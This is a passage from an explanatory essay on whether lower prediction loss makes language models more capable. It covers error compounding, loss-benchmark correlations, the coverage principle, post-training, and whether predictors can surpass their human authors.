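A small improvement can also matter because errors add up over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out the arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it can complete with probability s is therefore about

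ln s ÷ ln p

steps long. For an even chance of success, a model with 99 per cent accuracy can manage 69 steps, and one with 99.9 per cent can manage 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would look less than one percentage point better.

This formula is about accuracy, but in a simple case it also applies to log loss. Suppose each step has one right answer and the model samples its answer from its own probabilities. Its loss on a step is then −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the right answer, and the length of task it can complete half the time is 0.69 divided by its loss per step in nats. As with the judge, halving the reducible loss doubles this length. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes a similar point about hard problems, where the last few tokens a model gets wrong can determine whether it succeeds.

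But only the loss on the steps of the task matters here. The average over web pages also includes loss from misjudged names and date formats, most of which have nothing to do with the task. A model may also notice a mistake and correct it, which the formula rules out.

Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from the formula. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had fewer than half of its runs fully right. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones.

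Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant p was too optimistic. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. At the same point in the task, the model made new mistakes more often when it had seen more wrong answers. They suspect that training to predict text is partly responsible, because a text with many errors so far is likely to contain more. An ideal predictor would do the same if it inferred that a careless writer had made the errors, so this weakness might remain even at the entropy floor.

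Larger models still showed the effect, but models trained to think before answering did not. The thinking models could also do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without thinking, while R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. Much of the gain in task length therefore came from post-training and extra computation during use, neither of which requires a lower loss on human text.

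## Does lower loss mean a more capable model?

A model can become more capable without predicting human text any better. To study whether better prediction makes a model more capable, researchers compare models' loss with their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

### Models with the same loss and the same training data

The cleanest evidence that lower loss means a more capable model comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies of each during training, and gave the copies twelve tests, from quiz questions to school mathematics. Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, even when one came from a small model late in training and the other from a large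 model early in training. Another 28 smaller models, trained on varying amounts of text, followed the same curves of score against loss.

On some tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. But on GSM8K and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, no model did better than guessing until its loss reached about 2.2 nats per token. Below that, scores climbed. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave the right answer, so all-or-nothing marking did not create it.

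The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer used here. The experiment shows that model size and length of training affected these scores almost entirely through the loss. Because every model learned from the same data, it doesn't show that models trained on different data would score the same at the same loss.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made that harder comparison in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured the loss of about 30 public base models from many organisations on recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers. They then compared loss on web pages with average benchmark scores for knowledge and common sense, loss on code with scores for coding, and loss on mathematical papers with scores for mathematics. In each area, scores fell almost linearly as loss rose, with a correlation of about −0.95.

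This is strong evidence that lower loss goes with higher scores across a wide range of models. But the models differed greatly in size and training, and a developer with more computing power and better data will usually do better on both measures. A correlation of −0.95 also leaves about a tenth of the variation in scores unexplained, so when two models have similar losses, the one with the higher loss can still score higher. The choice of text matters too, since a model's loss on mathematical papers may predict its mathematical ability better than its loss on web pages does.

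### Forecasting scores from loss

Developers use the relation between loss and capability to estimate how good a large model will be before they train it. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta trained a series of small models and fitted a curve that predicts the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark from the amount of computing used in training. It then fitted a second curve, which also used data from the Llama 2 models, to convert that loss into accuracy. The method needs two steps because loss falls smoothly as computing increases, while accuracy may stay at the level of guessing through large increases in computing before it rises.

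Meta tried this on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The largest of the small runs used 10²² arithmetic operations, and the final model, with 405 billion parameters, used 3.8 × 10²⁵. The forecast for the final model was still only slightly too low. This is weaker evidence about text prediction than it may seem, because the forecast's intermediate step used the loss on the benchmark's own answers, not on ordinary text.

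Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They forecast the scores of a 7-billion- and a 13-billion-parameter model using small models that took 1 per cent as much compute to train. The forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

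Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss on the right answer would not be enough to predict its multiple-choice accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 40 per cent. It answers correctly if the other three have 20 per cent each, but wrongly if one of them has 45 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) identified this dependence as a main reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

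Averaging over many tests hides how unpredictable many of them are. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error of larger models from their loss on web text, using training runs that took a twentieth of the computing. They averaged over 17 tests, chosen from 46 because a small model did clearly better than chance on them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the tests individually and found that only 39 per cent followed a predictable trend. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, moved up and down, got worse or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change which training data looked best for a task.

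Those models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and were probably too weak to show any trend on many of the tests. So the result is stronger evidence against forecasting from small models than against the idea that a large enough drop in loss makes a model more capable.

### Equal loss, different abilities

Training data can break the link between loss and ability, as Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found with more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. Models trained on the same data lay on one curve of the form

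L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test.

Here E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on those data could reach on the general text and on the tests, and K and κ are fitted numbers.

Changing the training data from one web collection to another moved the whole curve, so two models trained on different collections could have the same loss on general text but clearly different losses on the tests. Almost no other change had much effect, whether to model size, context length or training settings. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, which has a quite different design, shifted the curve only slightly. This fits what Du and colleagues found, since they had kept the data fixed.

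The two constants in the formula are limits set by the training data, not entropies. A model could ideally predict text like its training data and still have reducible loss on exam questions, if that data contained little like them. Lower test loss also doesn't guarantee any visible ability. The Mamba models' loss on ARC Challenge fell along the expected curve, but their accuracy never rose above chance.

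Hong Liu and colleagues (2022) found that models with the lowest possible loss can still differ in how well they do other tasks after further training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, they trained models to fill in missing words in simplified artificial text, for which the minimum loss could be calculated. Among the models that reached it, larger ones did better, as did those whose training had continued after the loss stopped falling. The choice of training algorithm also affected the results.

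This can happen even when all the models make the same ideal predictions, because two networks can compute the same probabilities in different ways, some of which are easier to adapt to a new task. The experiments show that "ideal predictor" describes a class of programs, which need not be equally good starting points for post-training. They used simplified data, so they don't show how large the effect is for real text.

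### Tasks that got worse

On a few tasks, larger models with lower loss did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes eleven such tasks, collected through a public contest. In one, the prompt is an instruction to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the beginning "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder". They had learned the proverb better, which lowers loss on almost every page where it occurs, but here they completed it instead of following the instruction.

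Most of these trends did not last. Wei and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. Scores kept falling on only four tasks, but on six they fell and then rose again in the largest model. Giving the models a worked example or letting them reason in writing helped further. GPT-4 later answered every question correctly on one of the tasks, which asks whether a bet was wise when its outcome suggests the opposite.

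An ideal predictor should have no difficulty with the proverb, because people who write "a quotation that ends in the word 'heavy'" normally go on to give one. A model that ignores the instruction has reducible loss on such pages, but it may learn to handle them late because they are rare. Common misconceptions are different. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked questions that many people answer wrongly, the largest models were generally the least truthful. If most writers would give the false answer in that context, lower loss makes a model more likely to give it too, and nothing in the prediction task will reverse the trend.

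### Two large base models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of recent base models. On their educational web pages, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had about twice the estimated reducible loss of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. If reducible loss were a good guide to general ability, DeepSeek's model should be clearly weaker.

The table lists the losses in bits per byte and the benchmark scores in per cent. The scores for the first three models, all tested in the same way, come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, and those for the fourth come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). TriviaQA contains quiz questions, SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions in many fields, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

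| | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Kimi-K2-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, recent web pages | 0.570 | 0.527 | 0.491 | 0.481 |
| Loss, educational pages | – | – | 0.638 | 0.682 |
| TriviaQA | 76.0 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| MMLU | 86.1 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 90.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 34.2 | 39.2 | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.8 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| MATH | 61.0 | 60.1 | 70.2 | 64.5 |

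Kimi-K2-Base has the lower loss on the educational pages, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scores higher on four of the five tests, all except MATH. On the recent web pages, DeepSeek's model has the slightly lower loss, which matches the results on every test except MATH. So the disagreement is as much between the two measurements of loss as between loss and ability. The short context on the educational pages may have handicapped one model more than the other. Their training data may also have suited the two kinds of page differently.

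The benchmark scores are not strictly comparable either, because each company ran its own tests. DeepSeek measured 65.5 on MMLU-Pro and 45.0 on SuperGPQA for DeepSeek-V3.2-Base, a later version of V3. Moonshot measured 60.6 and 39.2 for V3 itself. Some of that difference must come from improvements between the versions, but if all of it came from the testing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead on MMLU-Pro would disappear and its lead on SuperGPQA would shrink from nine points to about three. On MATH, the two companies got nearly the same score for the older models, so Kimi's lead there is probably real.

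Among the three models Moonshot tested, the ranking by loss on recent web pages matches the rankings on TriviaQA, MMLU and SuperGPQA. It doesn't match those on MMLU-Pro and MATH, where Qwen2.5-72B narrowly beats DeepSeek-V3-Base despite a loss 0.043 bits higher. TriviaQA scores should follow loss most readily, since web pages are full of names and facts. Competition mathematics makes up a tiny part of those pages, and a developer can greatly improve a model's score on it by adding mathematical text to the training data.

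*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model has a lower loss than an earlier DeepSeek model, V4-Pro-Base, on every held-out collection of text, with about a third as many parameters. Yet it scores lower on MATH (61.1 against 64.5) and only slightly higher on MMLU-Pro (74.1 against 73.5). At this level, a lower loss on general text is at best a weak guide to which of two models is better at mathematics.

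### The coverage principle

Benchmarks of base models may also be the wrong thing to predict, because most developers care about how good a model will be after post-training. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why average loss can be misleading about this. It begins with best-of-N, a simple method in which a model writes N answers to a question and a checker, such as a program that tests code, picks out a correct one if there is any. The model can be wrong most of the time, as long as it gives a good answer a probability that is not much less than one in N.

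Their measure of failure is the coverage profile. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the source of the training data gives answer y to question x, and let q(y|x) be the model's probability for the same complete answer. Then

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N],

where the answers are drawn from the source. It is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so a lower value is better.

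The reducible loss on a whole answer is the average of log π/q, while coverage depends only on how often π/q is very large. The average can improve because a model assigns more probability to answers that were already likely, even as a few other answers become too improbable for it to produce in practice.

Suppose a source always gives the right answer to each of 100 problems. Model A assigns each right answer a probability of one eighth. Model B assigns 90 of them a probability of one half each, and the other ten a probability of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰) each.

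| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer | 3.0 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Problems solved with one try each | 12.5% | 45% |
| Problems solved within 100 tries each | almost 100% | 90% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 10% |

B has the lower loss and is much better with a single try, but A is better with 100 tries. This matters for reinforcement learning, which strengthens good answers that the model has produced itself. B would need about 700,000 tries for an even chance of solving one of its ten hard problems, so in practice it would produce no good answers to those problems for training to strengthen, while A could learn from all 100 problems.

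A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage. If D is the reducible loss on a whole answer in nats, Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ D / (ln N − 1)

for any N above e. At the floor D is zero, so an ideal predictor covers everything its source can write. Above the floor, the guarantee soon becomes useless for long answers, because D adds up over the tokens. A reducible loss of only 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens. To be sure of missing no more than a tenth of such answers, one would need an N of about 10⁴⁴.

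Real coverage can be far better than this, and the main theorem explains why. Suppose a coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average, and a model has seen 100 tosses, all tails. If the model copies the frequencies it has seen, it gives heads a probability of zero, so its expected log loss is infinite. But it fails to cover only one toss in 1,000. Log loss grows without limit as the probability given to an observed answer approaches zero, while coverage counts each missed answer once. For models trained to make their data as likely as possible, Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit on Cov_N that shrinks as the number of training examples grows and does not depend directly on the length of the answers. The coverage principle is that training to predict text improves coverage as a by-product, and does so faster than it improves the loss.

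However, coverage does not always improve as the loss falls. In the paper's experiments with small models on a graph reasoning problem, the divergence from the true probabilities kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of success within N tries, so choosing the saved copy with the lowest divergence did not give the best model. A better method was a tournament that compared the copies on held-out answers and penalized a copy for each answer to which another copy gave at least N times the probability.

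The theory assumes that the source gives good answers reasonably often. If the source is right only one time in ten, the model needs ten times as many tries as it would if the source were always right, and the upper bound on its failure rate is ten times higher. The proof that coverage is necessary applies to best-of-N. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning also fails without coverage, but the minimum it requires is unknown. Nobody can calculate the coverage of human text exactly, because that would require the true probabilities, as calculating the reducible loss would.

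A better predictor can be a worse starting point for reasons other than coverage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. After instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the model's parameters growing more sensitive to change during training.

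### What post-training does to the loss

Post-training tends to raise a model's loss on human text, and it can do so by making the model's answers more accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of writers answer a question correctly and 40 per cent make the same mistake. A base model that has learned these frequencies has the lowest possible loss on the answer, 0.97 bits, and its sampled answers are right 60 per cent of the time. If post-training raises the probability of the correct answer to 99 per cent, the model is almost always right, but its loss on what people write rises to 2.67 bits. The model may have learned nothing new about the question, since it already gave the correct answer the higher probability.

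Developers often limit this drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the divergence from the original model. The best answer probabilities under such a penalty are proportional to

q(y|x) exp(r(y)/β),

where q is the original model's probability and r is the reward. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on how good it is. An answer that the base model found a million times too unlikely therefore starts with a large handicap, which is the coverage problem again.

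Post-training changes a model's confidence as well as its wording. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy on part of MMLU rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions, found that reinforcement learning lowered scores on several older language tests. Mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training reversed much of the decline.

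Scores on other tests rise much more after post-training. Kimi K2 goes from 69.2 to 81.1 on MMLU-Pro and from 48.1 to 75.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro goes from 73.5 to 87.5 on MMLU-Pro. Both MMLU-Pro gains are much larger than the 4.3-point difference between the two base models. The gains don't come from added factual knowledge, because Kimi K2 drops from 35.3 to 31.0 on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts. Some of the gains come from different test conditions rather than post-training, since the base model was shown a few examples before answering, while the post-trained model could write up to 8,000 tokens.

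Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds new abilities rather than making existing ones reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one try per problem, but that the base models solved more problems when both had hundreds of tries. This would be expected if training mostly made models more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained for much longer and reported progress on problems that the base model had failed on every try. Both results are compatible with the idea that post-training starts from the base model's abilities but can extend them.

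### Why recent systems are poor evidence about pure predictors

The assistants and agents of 2026 get much of their skill from post-training and from reasoning at length before they answer, so their successes don't show what text prediction alone can achieve. Comparing base models only partly avoids this problem, because their training text is no longer a plain sample of human writing.

Many developers now add a phase called mid-training, in which the model still learns only by predicting text, but the text is chosen to teach particular skills. *K2-V2* (2025) reports scores after each stage of mid-training for a 70-billion-parameter model unrelated to Kimi K2. The model's MATH score was 27.8 before mid-training, 41.1 after two stages and 94.7 after the third. Meanwhile, its MMLU score barely changed, from 74.3 to 75.0, and its HellaSwag score fell from 87.8 to 86.6. In HellaSwag, the model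 picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, which is closer to ordinary text prediction than the other two tests are.

One score rose threefold while the others stayed flat because the model had learned to predict a different kind of text. No plausible change in its loss on web pages could explain that pattern. DeepSeek likewise added records of AI agents at work during V4's mid-training, and kept mathematics and code as core parts of its training data.

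Such a model can have a low loss on worked solutions without being any closer to the floor on human text in general. Its score on MATH is weak evidence of what a pure predictor with the same loss on web pages could do, and a poor score would be equally weak evidence of what prediction can't teach. Controlled families of models, like the one Du and colleagues trained on a single mixture of text, are better evidence. In that family, lower loss brought higher scores. But the best of those models were far less capable than the base models of 2026, and nobody has published a comparable experiment with models close to the floor.

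## Would a predictor at the floor write better than its authors?

To write with a language model, a program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An ideal predictor's probabilities are the true ones, so it would produce every passage as often as people write it. Its essays would contain spelling mistakes, false claims and dull sentences as often as human essays do. If 80 per cent of pupils get 52 − 38 right, 80 per cent of its answers would be right, even if it had worked out the correct answer every time. A predictor's writing can therefore be much worse than its abilities would allow.

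In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. Suppose several experts answer the same questions equally often, and we score every answer. A model that has learned their combined probabilities exactly will get the average of their scores, so the best expert does at least as well as the model.

People write more about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can then beat every one of its authors overall. Suppose a lawyer and a cook each get 90 per cent of questions right in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, and each writes 90 per cent of the answers in their own field. Ordinary samples from an ideal predictor would be right 84 per cent of the time in both fields. That is better than either person's average of 60 per cent across the two fields, but worse than the lawyer's 90 per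 cent in law.

An ideal predictor would also be fast, because it would produce text in one pass that is as good as what people publish after revision.

### Is prediction harder than being a human?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is harder than being a human. Someone can make up any nonsense word they like, but a predictor has to guess which one they chose. Likewise, an actress who reproduces your errors has to know which ones you would make.

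Jan Kulveit replied the next day. He agreed that human intelligence sets no upper limit on text prediction but called the comparison wrong. Brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will register, and doing that perfectly would mean understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. A physicist analysing particle collider data, for example, has to predict the combined results of a vast number of collisions.

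Kulveit argued that we can compare predicting text with predicting one's surroundings only at stated levels of performance, because neither task has a highest level. Predicting text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting one's surroundings well enough to live an ordinary life, but this compares near-perfect performance on one task with ordinary competence on the other. At the level GPT-4 had reached, he found the two tasks hard to rank, because GPT-4 predicted text better than people could but could not do what people do.

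Yudkowsky answered that he had meant something narrower, that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He was responding to people who argue that a model trained to imitate human text can never become smarter than the people who wrote the text. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder than perfectly doing the tasks people evolved to do. Kulveit and Yudkowsky therefore agree that the pressure to improve does not stop at human level, although Kulveit still thought parts of the essay's argument for this were invalid.

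They also disagreed about how much this matters for real systems. Kulveit pointed out that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that we learn almost nothing about them from the difficulty of the task. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet someone who guesses at random still wins a third of the games. A model well above the entropy floor may similarly face a very demanding task and have only ordinary success at it.

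Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also compares brains to text predictors, and distinguishes the task that shaped a system from what the system does. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, but a person solving an equation is not thinking about reproduction. In the same way, a network that learned by predicting tokens may contain quite general methods of calculation. We can't tell which methods it contains from the training task alone, so we have to examine the network itself.

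### Hidden knowledge in a chess model

Kulveit doubted that the actress was a good analogy for real models. The easiest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to run the same faulty process, and a predictor that does this may not contain the right answer. Random errors would take too many resources to predict individually.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this with Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves of players at any rating. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake when given a low rating and the best move when given a high one. They checked whether the network's internal activity still contained the relevant facts about the board, such as which pieces were under threat. Linear formulas applied to that activity recovered 172 such facts with about 96 per cent accuracy, and the accuracy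 hardly changed with the rating.

Next, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. When they trained the layer using only the activity produced at the highest rating, it still reached 80.0 per cent at low ratings. The last layer can only reweight information already there, so the network had kept most of the information needed to find the best move even when it predicted a worse one.

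This is strong evidence that a predictor can have more ability than it shows, but the evidence has limits. Maia-2 processes the board before it takes the rating into account, so it is less surprising that facts about the board survive. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each kind of fact, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that involved other facts. Because Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already solves when given a high rating, the experiment reveals hidden knowledge only up to the level of the strong players Maia-2 imitates. They add that language models may work differently.

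### Choosing the prompt

The simplest way to get better text from a predictor is to give it a beginning that a better author would have written. For example, if a grandmaster's name appears above a game, an ideal predictor will predict a grandmaster's moves.

In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Tom Shlomi argued that prompts could get a predictor further, because texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records in the training data name the winner first, a good enough predictor might play better than any human when prompted with "This is a game which white wins". Suppose only 1 per cent of players would find a move, and White wins 90 per cent of the games in which it is played but 1 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, knowing that White wins raises the probability of this move from 1 to 48 per cent. But most choices affect the result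 less. If 10 per cent of players choose a move that wins 60 per cent of the time and the alternatives win 50 per cent, the prompt raises its probability only from 10 to 12 per cent.

Another commenter, titotal, replied that such a model would still be matching patterns in human games, and that the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it. Shlomi was describing what an ideal predictor could do, while titotal was mostly concerned with how capable a real system is for a given amount of computing power.

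An ideal predictor also uses the prompt as evidence about who is writing. The heading "A one-page proof of Fermat's last theorem" usually comes before a faulty proof, so the predictor would write one too. A prompt can select the best authors or the luckiest outcomes, but it cannot make the predictor write something that nobody would plausibly have written after those words.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

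Another method changes how the program picks each token. Sampling at temperature τ replaces each probability p(w) with

p(w)^(1/τ) / Σ p(v)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At one half, the probability of "tea" after "a cup of" rises from 50 to 66 per cent, and near zero the program practically always picks "tea".

For questions with a right answer, sampling at low temperature works like a vote among the authors. Suppose 40 per cent of people get a question right and the others are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. An ordinary sample is right 40 per cent of the time, but the most likely answer is always right. But if the other 60 per cent share one misconception, low temperature gives the wrong answer every time.

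Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on the written moves of online chess games. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

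The model with a limit of 1500 did not outperform the players who produced its training games. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those games had too little variety, and the stronger players' moves did vary less in common positions. If that explains the result, the method helps less when the authors are already good or share the same weaknesses.

Abreu and colleagues found a larger effect in an artificial setting, where simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

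But a majority vote uses only the probabilities of what people would write. If an ideal predictor had worked out a winning move that no player would consider, it would still give that move a very low probability, and lowering the temperature would make the move even less likely. Zhang and colleagues say their results show errors being removed and are not evidence of new solutions or new abstract reasoning. Low temperature also does little to improve a novel, because the most likely next word is often only the most conventional one.

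### Combining what different authors know

A model could also answer a question that none of its authors could. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born. Neither expert could name the birthplace of the book's author, but their two facts together give it. Abreu and colleagues gave a model 80,000 examples of such two-step facts in which one expert knew both steps, then tested it on facts that no single expert knew. It got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for the best simple shortcut. When the model first wrote down the linking fact, its accuracy rose to more than 60 per cent.

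The improvement from written steps bears on a question Christiano raised in reply to Yudkowsky. A model can predict the outcome of a news story directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome. If the second way gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought. Written reasoning can then take the model beyond what any one author knew, but the steps are still ones that people would take. Abreu and colleagues note that their account does not cover the discovery of new skills.

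Post-training removes that restriction, because it can reward an answer for being right even if a person would be very unlikely to write it. It needs a way to check answers, and it works best when the base model already produces good answers now and then, as the coverage principle implies. Post-training can also teach a model things it did not know before, so success after long post-training is weaker evidence of hidden ability than the retraining of Maia-2's last layer, which changed only 8 per cent of the network's parameters.

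### Do mistakes accumulate?

All these methods assume that a model can write a long text without going astray. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it cannot. In the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

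P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of making no errors is 37 per cent over 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent over 1,000. LeCun concluded that language models that write one token at a time "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

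LeCun's argument about accumulating errors does not apply to an ideal predictor in the way he intended. Such a predictor produces any given long text exactly as often as people write it, so its errors accumulate no faster than a human author's. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explained how errors could accumulate in a model above the entropy floor. In commentary on a chess game, a model may write that the queen was captured when it is still on the board. The model then continues as if the queen were gone and chooses moves to fit. Chess books rarely contain this kind of mistake, so the training text has few examples of how to recover from it.

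The commenter also derived that as a model's text gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable as human writing. This is the same evidence that lets Barnett and Besiroglu's ideal judge tell a model from a person. But a text can be recognisable as a model's without containing errors that matter, so the derivation does not establish LeCun's formula.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* also assumes, in its analysis of how the quality of long outputs declines, that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and argues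 that the open question is whether these assumptions hold for trained systems that use a checker.

A model's errors are not independent of each other, which can make its results worse or better than the formula predicts. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. But models also recover from some errors. In an experiment described in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), all the models tested, with 7 to 671 billion parameters, corrected some of the mistakes planted in their reasoning, including models not advertised as trained to do so. Every model except DeepSeek's R1 still did clearly worse than without the planted mistakes.

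Tokens also differ in importance. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements that only about 9 per cent of tokens depend much on distant context. They propose that a text's correctness depends mainly on k key tokens:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and all others. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1 per cent error rate, and the others are always right, it is correct 40 per cent of the time instead of 0.004. But if 9 per cent of tokens are key at every length, the decline is still exponential, only slower. To avoid that, k must grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single test.

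Other researchers have tried to reduce the accumulation of errors directly. In *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025), Gat, Shaul and colleagues at Meta's AI laboratory let a model go back and replace tokens it had recently written. Their method works with existing models after a little extra training. The long-task experiments of Sinha and colleagues showed that reasoning before answering also makes a large difference. DeepSeek's R1 produced much longer runs of correct steps than DeepSeek-V3. Both models have the same basic design and write one token at a time, so the improvement came from further training and longer reasoning, without the major redesign that LeCun thought necessary.
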